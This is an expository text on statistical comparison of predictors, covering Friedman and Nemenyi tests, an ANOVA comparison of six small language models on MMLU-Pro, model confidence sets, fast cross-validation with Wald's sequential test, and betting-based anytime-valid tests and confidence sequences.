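Demšar recommends the Friedman test for tables whose rows are data sets rather than examples. For instance, he compares the decision-tree program with its three tuned versions on 14 data sets. Each score was an average from cross-validation, so the program built new trees for every data set. The mean ranks were 3.14 for the original and 2.00, 2.89 and 1.96 for the tuned versions. These ranks give χ²_F = 9.28 and F = 3.69, and F exceeds its threshold of 2.85.

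This test assesses whether some training methods tend to rank higher than others on new problems. Comparing losses on single examples instead assesses whether one trained predictor will do better on new examples of the same problem. The sample size in Demšar's test is 14, the number of data sets, so more test examples cannot make up for having few data sets. Ranks are useful here because a two-point accuracy gain may mean very different things on different problems.

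The data sets must also represent the problems of interest, which is hard to guarantee. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, show how a selection can mislead. They modified a standard classifier by deleting the first quarter of every time series, and listed 20 data sets on which this reduced the error rate. A sign test on those 20 would give p = 0.000002. Across all 85 data sets in the archive, the modified classifier beat the original by at least one percentage point on only 19.

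In Demšar's example, the Nemenyi test at 0.05 finds no significant pair, because the critical difference is 1.25 and the largest gap in average rank is 1.18. At 0.10 the critical difference is 1.12, and the original program is significantly worse than two of the tuned versions. The third tuned version is not significantly different from any of the other three programs. Demšar concludes that the data are insufficient to place it. Treating "not significantly different" as "equal" would make this version equal to programs that differ from each other.

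Demšar introduced diagrams of such results, which join predictors with a bar if they do not differ significantly. Readers can easily misread the bar as a tie. *Unveiling Statistical Significance of Online Regression over Multiple Datasets* (Abu-Shaira and Shi, 2025) compared eight regression methods on eight data sets and found χ²_F = 29.2. The best method had a mean rank of 1.25, so it almost always came first. But the critical difference was 3.71, so the test does not separate it from four of the other seven methods, whose mean ranks range from 3.9 to 4.9.

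### Six language models on the same questions

Mandujano Reyes treats single questions as the units again and tests for equal average scores instead of comparing ranks. The method writes each score as

score = overall average + model effect + question effect + remainder

The model effects are fixed quantities to estimate, while the question effects are random because the questions are a sample. The null hypothesis is that all the model effects are equal. The test is a repeated-measures analysis of variance. Its statistic, F, is the ratio of the variation between the models' averages to the variation left after removing the model and question effects. With two models, F is the square of the paired t statistic.

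The data are the answers that six open models, each with about 6 or 7 billion parameters, gave to 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Mandujano Reyes drew the questions in proportion from all 14 subjects and chose models with similar accuracies, from 23.8% to 29.1%. The analysis gives F = 4.45 and p = 0.0005. If we ignore which answers belong to the same question, F falls to 2.90 and p rises to 0.013.

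Of the 15 pairs, 5 differ significantly without a correction, and 3 still do after either the Bonferroni correction (threshold 0.0033) or the Holm correction. The table shows the 5 pairs that differ without a correction. Its last column comes from a mixed model with a random effect for each subject.

| Pair | Gap (points) | p, paired test | p, mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 5.3 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
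| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 4.0 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B | 3.8 | 0.003 | 0.0034 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.7 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Yi-6B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 3.3 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The difference between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B just misses significance under the mixed model. Mandujano Reyes presents this as a borderline case in which two defensible methods give different results. The paired test seems the better choice, because the mixed model assumes that every difference has the same standard error, 1.30 points, while the paired standard errors range from 1.13 points for the two Yi models to 1.40 points for a pair from different families.

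The random effect for subjects does not help here because it raises or lowers every model's score equally, so it cancels out of the differences. F is 4.45 with or without it. The statistical model does not account for subjects that favour a particular model, and such subjects increased the number of unresolved MMLU-Pro pairs in Kotawala's analysis. An earlier version with a subject effect but no question effect had a larger standard error, 1.57 points, because it lost the benefit of pairing.

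Mandujano Reyes also reports a Friedman statistic of 22.2 as a check that does not assume normality. But for right-or-wrong scores the Friedman statistic is Cochran's Q, which the Iman–Davenport formula converts to exactly the same F of 4.45, so the two results had to agree and the check adds no reassurance.

### Model confidence sets

Someone who has to choose a model may not need a verdict on every pair. Hansen and colleagues instead look for the predictors with the lowest risk, of which there may be several, by elimination:

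1. Test whether all the remaining predictors have equal risk.
2. If the test rejects, remove the worst predictor and return to step 1.
3. If it does not reject, stop. The remaining predictors form the model confidence set.

The test statistic is the largest paired t statistic among the remaining pairs, and the predictor to remove is the one with the higher average loss in that pair. The threshold comes from a bootstrap. The original paper also offered a statistic that compares each predictor with the group average. In *Corrigendum to "The Model Confidence Set"*, Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) correct a programming error in their simulations and now recommend the pairwise version, which gives smaller sets.

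In large samples, a set built with tests at level 0.05 contains all of the best predictors with probability at least 95%. Repeating the test does not push the error rate above 5%. With enough data, the procedure removes every inferior predictor before it can remove any of the best. The remaining predictors then have equal risk, so the next test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time, and if it does not reject, the procedure stops.

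The table applies the method to the six language models, using the Nemenyi values of q as approximate thresholds instead of a bootstrap.

| Models left | Largest t | Threshold | Model removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.17 | 2.85 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 2.73 | Yi-6B |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.57 | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat |
| 3 | 1.52 | 2.34 | none |

Three models survive: Mistral-7B-v0.1, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Yi-6B-Chat. The removal of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat is a close call that a bootstrap might reverse.

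The surviving models may not be equally good, because the procedure stops as soon as a test fails to reject. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is 2.0 points more accurate than Yi-6B-Chat in the sample (90% interval for the difference: −0.2 to 4.2 points). With far fewer questions, all six models would probably have survived. Hansen and colleagues consider it a strength that uninformative data produce a large set, which is true if readers treat the set as a list of models that might be the best. Both A and B stay in the set with the ten invented examples, but only B stays with the hundred.

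The guarantee relies on large-sample approximations, so rare large losses can undermine it just as they undermine the t-test. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, add that the analyst must fix the sample size in advance and that the loss differences must behave the same way throughout the evaluation. Their version allows continuous monitoring, as do the anytime-valid rankings in a later section.

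To show that several predictors are equally good, the analyst can run an equivalence test on every pair. If the analyst claims equivalence only when every pair passes, each test can use the 0.05 level without a correction. When that claim is false, at least one pair is outside the margin, and the test for that pair wrongly passes at most 5% of the time. An analyst who reports whichever pairs pass needs a correction, because each non-equivalent pair adds another chance of a false claim. The three surviving language models would fail the test of all pairs with a margin of 2 points, since the interval for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B-Chat extends to 4.2.

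## A sequential procedure for discarding worse predictors: fast cross-validation

A model confidence set requires the losses of every predictor, so all of them must be trained first, and training is often the slowest part. Tuning a learning method may involve hundreds of configurations of its settings, and ordinary cross-validation trains several predictors for each. Krueger and colleagues published a faster procedure in 2015 and released it as the R package CVST. It first trains every configuration on a small part of the data, then drops those that repeatedly perform worse than the others before training the rest on more data.

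### Hoeffding races

In 1994, Maron and Moore, in *Hoeffding Races*, proposed an earlier way to save effort. All the models still in the race predict the same randomly chosen example, then another, and so on. Each model's average error has an interval around it from Hoeffding's inequality. A model leaves the race when the lower end of its interval is above the upper end of the best model's. With m models, n examples in total and errors that span a range R, the half-width after j examples is

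R √(ln(2nm/δ) / (2j))

The factor nm is a Bonferroni correction over all models and steps, so if the examples are independent, the race keeps the best model with probability at least 1 − δ.

Maron and Moore ran races between 95 models with δ = 0.01. On a robot-control problem with 972 examples, the race took 15,637 predictions instead of 92,340 and left six models. On a problem about pool shots with 259 examples, it took 22,095 instead of 24,605 and left 75. They cite the pool problem as an example of models that "perform equally well". The 75 models may have been similar, but the race is little evidence of it, because the half-width after 259 examples is 17% of the error range, so two models could both survive with average errors a third of the range apart.

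The intervals are wide partly because each model has its own, which loses the benefit of pairing. Krueger and colleagues recount that Alice Zheng and Misha Bilenko later replaced the intervals with paired t-tests. Races also reduce only the work of making predictions, which was enough for Maron and Moore because their models stored the data and needed almost no training.

### Marking configurations as "top" or "flop"

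Fast cross-validation divides the work into S steps, ten by default. At step s it does the following:

1. Train each remaining configuration on the first s/S of the data, and record its loss on every other data point.
2. Sort the configurations by mean loss, lowest first.
3. Test the best two for a difference, then the best three, and so on. Use Cochran's Q for right-or-wrong scores and the Friedman test for squared errors. With K configurations left, the threshold for each test is 0.05/(K − 1).
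4. When a test rejects, mark the configuration just added and all those after it as "flop". Mark the ones before it as "top".
5. Drop any configuration with too many flops on its record. Stop if the remaining records look alike, and otherwise go on to the next step.

Within a step, the tests compare trained predictors on the same examples. But the procedure keeps the record for each configuration, which produces a new predictor at every step.

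Fast cross-validation saves time because its early steps train on small subsets of the data. Suppose that training time grows with the cube of the amount of data, as it does for some of the methods that Krueger and colleagues tried. For each configuration, the first three of ten steps then take 3.6% as long as training once on all the data. Tenfold cross-validation, which trains ten times on 90% of the data, takes as long as 7.3 full training runs. If almost every configuration is discarded at step 3, the procedure is up to about 200 times faster than tenfold cross-validation. If none is discarded, it takes 3.0 full runs per configuration, which is still less than half as long.

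Taken literally, this scheme would leave no data for testing at step 10. The released code, *R/CV.R*, avoids this by splitting the data into S + 1 parts. With 1,000 data points, it trains on about 91 and tests on about 909 at step 1, and does the reverse at step 10.

### Wald's sequential test

A configuration can get a flop by bad luck, so the procedure needs a rule for how many flops justify discarding it. It uses a test that Wald (1945) introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* for choosing between two specific hypotheses, H₀ and H₁, when data arrive one observation at a time. After each observation, the analyst divides the probability of all the data so far under H₁ by their probability under H₀. The analyst accepts H₁ if this likelihood ratio reaches an upper boundary A, accepts H₀ if it falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise collects another observation.

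Let α be the probability of accepting H₁ when H₀ is true, and β the probability of accepting H₀ when H₁ is true. Wald's boundaries are

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

The value of A comes from considering all the sequences of data that end at the upper boundary. Each is at least A times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Their total probability is 1 − β under H₁ and α under H₀, so 1 − β is at least Aα. The same argument at the lower boundary gives B. The error rates are approximate because the ratio usually jumps slightly past a boundary instead of landing on it. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis.

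In fast cross-validation, the observations are the marks on one configuration's record. Under H₀, the configuration is top with probability π₀ = 0.5 at each step, and under H₁ with a higher probability π₁. Krueger and colleagues choose π₁ so that even a configuration that is top every time reaches the upper boundary only at the last step:

π₁ = ½ [(1 − β)/α]^(1/S)

With the default settings of S = 10, α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, π₁ is about 0.78. Each top mark then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.57, and each flop multiplies it by 0.43. The boundaries are 90 and 0.101. Two flops in a row bring the ratio down to 0.19 and three bring it to 0.08, so no configuration can go in the first two steps, but one with three straight flops goes at step 3. Later steps demand more:

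| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top marks needed to stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

If the marks were independent and each configuration's probability of a top mark stayed constant, ten steps would remove 54% of configurations that get a top mark half the time and 4% of those that get one 78% of the time. The released code ignores the upper boundary when dropping configurations, so a configuration with a good early record must keep getting top marks to avoid being dropped.

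### Stopping when the records look alike

After each step, the procedure applies Cochran's Q to the surviving configurations' marks from the last few steps, three by default. The steps replace questions, and the configurations replace predictors. If the test finds no significant difference at the 0.05 level, the search ends and the procedure selects the survivor whose mean loss had the lowest average rank over those steps.

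Krueger and colleagues' pseudocode for this rule has the inequality backwards. It ends the search when p is at or below α, which is when the records differ significantly. The released code ends it when p is above 0.05, which matches their explanation. The pseudocode also sorts the mean losses in decreasing order, which would put the worst configuration first, whereas the code sorts them in increasing order. Anyone reimplementing the method should follow the code on both points.

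The stopping test is weak evidence that the surviving configurations are equally good. In an example run that Krueger and colleagues print in full, 13 configurations remained after four steps. Two had been in the top group at one step and six at three steps. Cochran's Q test on these records gave p = 0.62, so the search ended, even though the survivors' mean squared errors at the last step ranged from 0.0137 to 0.0150, a spread of 9%.

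With few survivors, the default test cannot find a difference. If two configurations remain, and over the last three steps one was always top and the other never was, chance alone would produce a split this lopsided a quarter of the time, so p = 0.25 and the search ends. With three survivors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/9. After the fourth step, the default procedure therefore always stops if three or fewer configurations are left, even though it has trained them on only about a third of the data. It can still choose the best survivor from the mean losses, but without checking whether their order changes with more training data.

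### What a top mark depends on

A top mark means only that a test did not reject, so it depends on the test's power as well as on the configuration. The power changes during a run because the test set shrinks from 909 points to 91. If one classifier is right and the other wrong on 10% of examples, the smallest accuracy gap detectable at a level of 0.05 and a power of 0.8 grows from 2.9 percentage points to 9.3. The power also depends on the threshold of 0.05/(K − 1), which starts at 0.00008 with 610 configurations and rises as configurations drop out.

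Krueger and colleagues present the large early test sets as an advantage, because precise comparisons partly make up for crude predictors. That is a good reason for the design, and low power late in a run at least tends to keep configurations rather than discard them. But low power also makes late top marks easier to earn, and the stopping rule uses only the latest marks.

Another difficulty is that the procedure sorts predictors by mean loss, while the Friedman test compares ranks. In the hundred invented examples, B comes first because it has the lower mean loss. The Friedman test rejects because A has the lower loss on 80 examples, and the procedure then gives A a flop. This is defensible, since B does have the lower mean loss, but the Friedman test did not compare mean losses.

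The mismatch can also separate configurations whose risks are equal. Suppose that D is −0.1 with probability 2/3 and +0.2 with probability 1/3, as in one of the populations in the first section. With 909 test points, the Friedman test will almost certainly reject. The two configurations are about equally likely to have the lower sample mean, and the one with the higher mean is marked as a flop. This problem doesn't arise with right-or-wrong scores, because Cochran's Q compares error rates.

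A configuration can also get a flop without being tested. If the second configuration in the sorted list triggers a rejection, the third gets a flop too, even if it is nearly identical to the first. Krueger and colleagues argue that the newly added configuration "must have triggered" the rejection because the earlier tests found nothing. This does not follow, since several small differences can add up to a significant result. They acknowledge that a poor configuration may mask a good one by chance, and suggest including many similar configurations so that if a good one is discarded, another that is almost as good may survive.

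### Changing success rates and overlapping data

Wald's calculation assumes that a configuration's marks are independent and that its chance of being top never changes. Neither assumption is true here. The chance changes because the predictors improve with more training data, some faster than others. In one of Krueger and colleagues' artificial problems, a setting that gives smoother curves looks better than the best setting until there are about 200 data points.

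Krueger and colleagues' main answer is the safety zone, the opening steps in which a configuration cannot be dropped even if it is a flop every time. The zone covers two of ten steps under the default settings. With 20 steps it covers seven, which raises the protected share of the data from 20% to 35%. If success rates stabilize within the zone, Wald's assumption of a constant rate holds afterwards. They know of no way to tell in advance how long the zone should be, though they expect this to matter less with large data sets. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) warns that the procedure may eliminate good models early when the original data set is small.

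Krueger and colleagues also prove an error bound for a configuration that gets only flops in the safety zone and is then top with a fixed probability, independently at each step. With ten steps, the procedure wrongly drops such a configuration 13% of the time if this probability is 0.9, and 6% of the time if it is 0.95. Most of the risk comes at step 3, where one more flop is enough to drop the configuration. The bound does not cover configurations whose probability of being top is still changing.

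For that case they simulated configurations that start with a 10% to 50% chance of being top at each step and later become top every time. The procedure dropped none that changed within the safety zone, but the share it dropped rose quickly as the change came later. This is because a configuration that flops in each of the first three steps is dropped at step 3, even if it would have been top in all seven remaining steps. The probability of three such flops is 73% if the early chance of being top is 10%, and 12.5% if it is 50%.

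The marks are also dependent, because successive steps reuse most of the same data. The test set at step 2 is nine-tenths of the test set at step 1, so a configuration that does badly on those examples by chance at step 1 is likely to do badly again at step 2. In the extreme case, where every later mark repeats the first, the procedure would drop 22% of configurations that have a 78% chance of being top, compared with 4% if the marks were independent.

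To check whether this matters in practice, Krueger and colleagues shuffled the data before every step, so that each step used a new split. They report no significant differences from the original version in preliminary experiments. This is mildly reassuring, but they do not say how large a difference could have gone undetected. Shuffling also removes only part of the dependence, since every split still comes from the same data set.

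### How well it worked

The evidence for the procedure is therefore mainly empirical. Krueger and colleagues compared it with full cross-validation on 15 benchmark data sets, using two learning methods on each. They searched 610 configurations in each case and repeated the search 50 times, with different halves of the data for training and testing. The average speed-up ranged from 5.5-fold to 112-fold across the 30 comparisons, and they reported a maximum of about 120-fold.

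The table shows some of the results. The error ratio is the error after full cross-validation divided by the error after the fast version, so a value below 1 means the fast version selected a worse predictor. The ranges are ±1.96 standard errors.

| Data set | Learning method | Error ratio | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumps | Support vector regression | 0.666 ± 0.030 | 37 |
| Blocks | Kernel ridge regression | 0.762 ± 0.022 | 81 |
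| Doppler | Kernel ridge regression | 0.766 ± 0.035 | 92 |
| Ringnorm | Kernel logistic regression | 0.814 ± 0.050 | 112 |
| German | Support vector machine | 0.981 ± 0.024 | 5.5 |
| Kin | Support vector regression | 0.996 ± 0.001 | 40 |

In 21 of the 30 comparisons, the fast version's error was lower than full cross-validation's or at most about 2% higher. It was most clearly worse on blocks, bumps and doppler, where a ratio of 0.666 means an error about 50% higher. These data sets have very fine-grained structure, so a configuration that can capture it may need more data than the early steps provide. The largest average speed-up was on ringnorm, where the error was also about 23% higher.

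Krueger and colleagues count a result as "on par or better" if the ratio plus 1.96 standard errors is above 1. By this rule, 13 of the 16 classification results pass and all 14 regression results fail. The rule again treats a non-significant difference as equality. The german result passes although its ratio could be as low as 0.957. The kin result fails, even though the data show it is within 0.5% of full cross-validation. The paper's discussion is more sensible, since it describes regression ratios of around 0.99 as nearly optimal.

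For regression, they also tried a less aggressive test that records only whether each error is unusually large for that configuration, and then applies Cochran's Q. It chose better configurations but took longer. The package offers this test as an option, but a bug in version 0.2-3 overwrites each configuration's mean squared error with its mean signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. A configuration whose predictions are consistently too low can therefore come first in the sorted list. The default setting is unaffected.

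Krueger and colleagues also measured the value of pairing by replacing the Friedman and Cochran tests with unpaired ones. The paired version was faster in 24 of the 30 comparisons and slower in four. On the pumadyn data set it was 18 to 26 times faster, because the paired tests identified bad configurations much sooner. They conclude that pairing saves time "with no impact on the accuracy", which is nearly right. A more powerful test sometimes drops good configurations as well as bad ones, but the two versions' errors were usually very close. With kernel ridge regression on the blocks data set, the unpaired version's error was about 4% lower.

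The procedure was also compared with random search, which trains randomly chosen configurations on all the data until it has used as much time as fast cross-validation. Fast cross-validation had the lower average error in all 14 regression comparisons, often by a wide margin. But with support vector machines for classification, random search did significantly better on six of the eight data sets.

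## Testing after every example

Fast cross-validation tests its candidates again each time new losses come in. People who compare two trained predictors often want to do the same, because each example may require an expensive model run or a paid human grader, and a clear result may appear early. With an ordinary test, repeated testing makes a false rejection more likely. Betting tests keep their error rate however often the analyst looks, and the analyst can also use the same bets to establish equivalence.

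### How repeated looks raise the error rate

Suppose A and B have equal risk, and an analyst runs a 5% test after every example, planning to stop at the first significant result. Successive tests share most of their data, but the statistic could cross the threshold at any of them. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the overall error rate in 1969 for cases including fair coin tosses, which is the sign test's model when neither predictor is more likely to win. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated the coin-toss case and matched nearly all the original figures to one significant digit. An analyst who tests after every toss falsely rejects about 17% of the time within 50 tosses, 23% within 100 and 26% within 150.

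Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the corresponding rates for normally distributed data with equally spaced tests:

| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false rejection | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 37% | 53% |

If the analyst keeps testing indefinitely, the false-positive rate approaches 100%. The standard deviation of the sum of the loss differences grows like √n, but the sum's largest excursions grow slightly faster, so the ratio of the sum to its standard deviation eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

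*Always Valid Inference* (2015) also simulated a more careful analyst, who stops only if the result is significant and there are enough data for a power of 0.8, according to a sample-size formula applied to the observed difference. In effect, the analyst waits for Kotawala's resolution ratio to reach 1. The false rejection rate was still more than twice the nominal level by 10,000 observations.

An analyst who can plan the tests in advance can use a stricter threshold for each. With ten equally spaced tests, Pocock's threshold is 0.0106. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes a more flexible scheme, in which the analyst decides beforehand how quickly to use up the 5% as data accumulate, but need not fix the number or timing of the tests. Unlike betting, both schemes require a planned total sample size.

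### Betting against the null hypothesis

Take the null hypothesis that B is no better than A, or E[D] ≤ 0, and assume that all losses lie between 0 and 1. A gambler who doubts this hypothesis starts with a wealth of 1. Before each example, the gambler chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1. The example then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λD

The wealth grows when B has the lower loss and shrinks when A does. It cannot become negative, because D is at least −1.

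If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of this factor is 1 + λE[D], which is at most 1. This holds whatever happened on earlier examples, provided that the gambler chooses λ before seeing the new one. A gambler who saw D first could bet only when it was positive and increase their wealth under any hypothesis. The expected wealth therefore never exceeds 1 under the null hypothesis. Stopping does not change this, since it is equivalent to setting λ to zero from then on. Wealth is thus an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and, if the null hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time.

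The test rejects when wealth reaches 1/α, or 20 for a level of 0.05. To see why this is safe, suppose that the gambler stops on reaching 1/α. Expected wealth after n examples is at least 1/α times the probability of having reached 1/α by then, and it is also at most 1. That probability is therefore at most α, for every n:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This is Ville's inequality. It holds for all sample sizes at once, so the analyst can check the wealth after every example, stop early, or collect more data after a disappointing result. At any point, 1 divided by the highest wealth so far is a valid p-value.

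The table shows the gambler's wealth on the invented data for several constant values of λ, if the pattern of ten examples keeps repeating in the same order.

| λ | Wealth after 10 examples | Wealth after 100 | Repetition in which wealth passes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 3.4 | 25th |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 9.3 | 14th |
| 0.75 | 1.36 | 21 | 10th |
| 1 | 1.45 | 41 | 9th |
| Average of the four | 1.30 | 18.7 | 11th |

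The test rejects at the 140th example with λ = 0.5 and at the 90th with λ = 1. To test for a difference in either direction, the analyst opens a second account that bets on A, with the factor 1 − λD, and rejects if either account reaches 2/α, which is 40 here.

Rare large losses make the t-test unreliable, but not the betting test. When one difference in eleven was +0.45 and the rest were small and negative, the t-test wrongly favoured A in at least 39% of samples of ten. A gambler who bets on A with λ = 1 gains at most 8% on each small difference, and would typically need almost 70 of them in a row for their wealth to reach 20. The probability that the next 70 examples all give small differences is about 0.1%.

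The argument for bets on B uses only the lower bound on D, so A's loss need not have an upper bound. The Wald likelihood ratio used in fast cross-validation is also a bet of this kind, with a λ of about 0.57 on each top mark.

### Choosing the stakes

Any λ chosen in time gives a valid test, but a bad choice can waste the data. Over many examples, wealth grows at the average rate of ln(1 + λD), which for small stakes is approximately

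λE[D] − λ²E[D²]/2

The best λ is then about E[D]/E[D²]. In the invented data this ratio is 1.25, so the largest permitted stake, 1, does best. But the analyst knows this only in hindsight, and λ = 1 is too risky in general because a single example with D = −1 would permanently reduce the gambler's wealth to zero.

Stakes that are too large can lose money even when B is better. Suppose that B alone is right on 11% of questions and A alone on 9%. The best λ is about 0.1, and wealth then typically takes about 3,000 questions to reach 20. With λ = 0.5, wealth shrinks by about 1.8% per question on average and approaches zero. Low wealth is therefore not evidence that two predictors are equally good, because it may result from poorly chosen stakes.

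One remedy is to adapt the bet λ as examples arrive. Before each example, the gambler estimates E[D]/E[D²] from the earlier examples and sets λ to that estimate, within limits that prevent ruin. The test is valid for i.i.d. examples because each λ depends only on earlier examples.

Another option is to divide the starting wealth among several accounts, each with its own constant λ. The average of the accounts is also an e-process, since each has an expected value of at most 1. Reporting only the richest account would not be valid. With four equal accounts, the total is always at least a quarter of what the best account would hold if it had started with all the wealth. This factor of four is fixed, so it matters less as wealth grows. In the invented data, the average passes 20 in the eleventh repetition, two later than the best single stake.

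### From bets to a confidence sequence

To estimate the risk difference, the analyst tests every possible value m of E[D] in the same way. For each m, the analyst uses one account to bet that the true value is higher, with the factor 1 + λ(D − m), and another to bet that it is lower, with the factor 1 − λ(D − m). The 95% interval after n examples contains every m for which both accounts are below 40. If m is the true value, the chance that either account ever reaches 40 is at most 5%. The intervals for all sample sizes therefore form a confidence sequence, which means that the probability that they all contain the true value is at least 95%.

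The table gives the intervals for the invented data with λ = 0.5. For comparison, it also gives the t intervals, which are approximate and allow for only one look at the data.

| Examples | Confidence sequence | t interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.85 to 0.95 | −0.10 to 0.21 |
| 100 | −0.03 to 0.14 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 to 0.073 | 0.042 to 0.066 |

After ten examples, the confidence sequence excludes almost no values. After 100, it is much narrower than the guaranteed intervals of Hoeffding and of Maurer and Pontil, which had a half-width of 0.27 even though they are valid at only one sample size. With λ fixed at 0.5, the interval would never become narrower than about 0.045 to 0.065. Adaptive stakes, or an average over many values of λ that includes very small ones, let it keep shrinking.

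An analyst who has fixed an equivalence margin in advance can declare the predictors equivalent as soon as the confidence sequence lies inside it. As with two one-sided tests, a 90% sequence is enough for a 5% error rate, so each account needs to reach only 20. In the invented data, with a margin of 0.10 and λ = 0.5, the analyst could declare equivalence at the 156th example. A single test based on Maurer and Pontil's interval needed about 690 examples.

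After an inconclusive result, the analyst can keep collecting data without increasing the error rate. If the intervals keep shrinking, they will eventually lie inside the margin when the true difference is less than the margin, or outside it when the difference is greater. A difference close to the margin may take a very long time to resolve.

### Comparing forecasters whose skill changes

Until now, E[D] has been a single number because the predictors were fixed and the examples i.i.d. In weather and sports forecasting, E[D] can change, because the events differ from one season to the next and the forecasters may revise their methods. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, therefore ask which of two forecasters has done better so far.

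Just before event i, both forecasts are known, and the event has some true probability given everything that has happened. Together these determine an expected loss difference, δᵢ. Nobody can observe δᵢ, because nobody knows the true probability. The quantity to estimate after t events is the average

Δₜ = (δ₁ + … + δₜ) / t

Given the past, each observed difference Dᵢ is an unbiased estimate of δᵢ, however the probabilities change and however the forecasters react to earlier results. The method therefore doesn't need independent or identically distributed examples, though it does need bounded losses.

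Two null hypotheses that coincide for i.i.d. data now differ. The stronger one is that B is no better than A on any event, so every δᵢ is at most zero. The weaker one is that B has never been ahead on average, so every Δₜ is at most zero. Choe and Ramdas give an example in which B is better by 0.1 on Sundays and worse by 1 on all other days. A gambler who notices this can make a lot of money by betting only on Sundays. Those winnings are good evidence against the stronger hypothesis, but they don't show that B is the better forecaster, because B is much worse on average.

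Adaptive betting thus tests only the stronger hypothesis when skill can change. A constant λ below 1 also works for the weaker one. Since 1 + x is never more than eˣ, the changing skill multiplies the gambler's wealth by at most exp(λ(δ₁ + … + δₜ)), and this is at most 1 if B has never been ahead on average. Choe and Ramdas use a related e-process. For differences between −1 and 1, it is

Eₜ = exp(λ Σ Dᵢ − ψ(λ) Σ (Dᵢ − γᵢ)²)

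where γᵢ is the average of the differences before event i, ψ(λ) = [−ln(1 − 2λ) − 2λ]/4, and λ is below 0.5. The second term is a charge for variability, so the evidence grows faster when the differences are steady. They average over λ and derive a matching confidence sequence.

On the hundred invented examples, this e-process reaches only about 4 even with the best λ, while plain betting with λ = 0.5 reaches 9.3. *Comparing Forecasters and Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, 2023) lists both kinds of method as suitable for fixed predictors on i.i.d. data, but plain betting seems the better choice in that setting.

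The two hypotheses can also lead to different conclusions on real forecasts. Choe and Ramdas compared methods for correcting rain forecasts at four airports. For one pair of methods in Frankfurt, an e-process developed by Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel for the stronger hypothesis exceeded 100, while the one for the weaker hypothesis ended at 1.3. There was strong evidence that one method had been better at some point, but almost none that it had been better on average.

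### Ten years of baseball forecasts

Choe and Ramdas's largest example covers the 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. They compared the website FiveThirtyEight's win probabilities with probabilities derived from betting odds. The loss was the Brier score, here the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a defeat. Always forecasting 50% gives a loss of 0.25 on every game.

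The betting odds did better. After the last game, the 95% confidence sequence for their average advantage over FiveThirtyEight ran from 0.0006 to 0.0027. The e-process was 2,979, above the threshold of 40 for rejecting the hypothesis that the odds had never been ahead on average.

The advantage was nevertheless small. The odds beat the constant 50% forecast by between 0.007 and 0.011, and judging by the midpoints of the two intervals, their lead over FiveThirtyEight was less than a fifth as large. An analyst who had fixed a margin of 0.003 in advance could have concluded both that the two forecasters differed and that they were equivalent to within that margin. That margin might suit a newspaper that prints the forecasts, but perhaps not somebody who bets on them.

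These conclusions are about the games already played. Choe and Ramdas stress that forecasters and events may change completely afterwards, so a claim about future performance needs another assumption, such as that the expected difference stays constant. For two fixed predictors and i.i.d. examples, the expected difference is constant, so its past average equals the risk difference on new examples.

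A long average can also hide a recent change. In Brussels, one rain-forecasting method's average lead over another was significant in 2012, not significant from late that year until late 2015, and significant again from 2016. A finding of equivalence is even easier to misread. If A was better by 0.1 on the first thousand events and B was better by 0.1 on the next thousand, the average difference is zero. With enough such data, the confidence sequence would lie inside a narrow margin, even though the forecasters were never equally good and B is now better.

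### The cost in power

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a study that enrolled pupils in pairs and checked the results after every ten pairs, up to 1,000. When there was no effect, repeating an ordinary 5% test at each check gave a false positive 37.6% of the time. An e-process protects against this however often the results are checked, but it has less power than an ordinary test run only once. The next table shows how often an e-process had detected a real effect by each sample size, and the power of an ordinary test run only once, at that size.

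| Pairs | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 21% | 48% | 92% |
| Ordinary test, one look | 52% | 81% | not given |

Part of the loss comes from averaging over many possible effect sizes, which puts some of the e-process's starting wealth on bets suited to effects far from the true one. Checking only every ten pairs also misses moments when the e-process briefly crosses 20.

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, February 2026) proposes a way to avoid most of the loss of power. The analyst starts with an ordinary test and a planned sample size N. After each observation, they calculate Q, the probability that this test will reject at N, given the data so far and assuming that the remaining data follow the null hypothesis. If Q passes a high threshold, set by simulation under the null hypothesis, the analyst stops and rejects.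 To leave room for early stopping, the final test uses a slightly stricter level, by default 4.75% instead of 5%.

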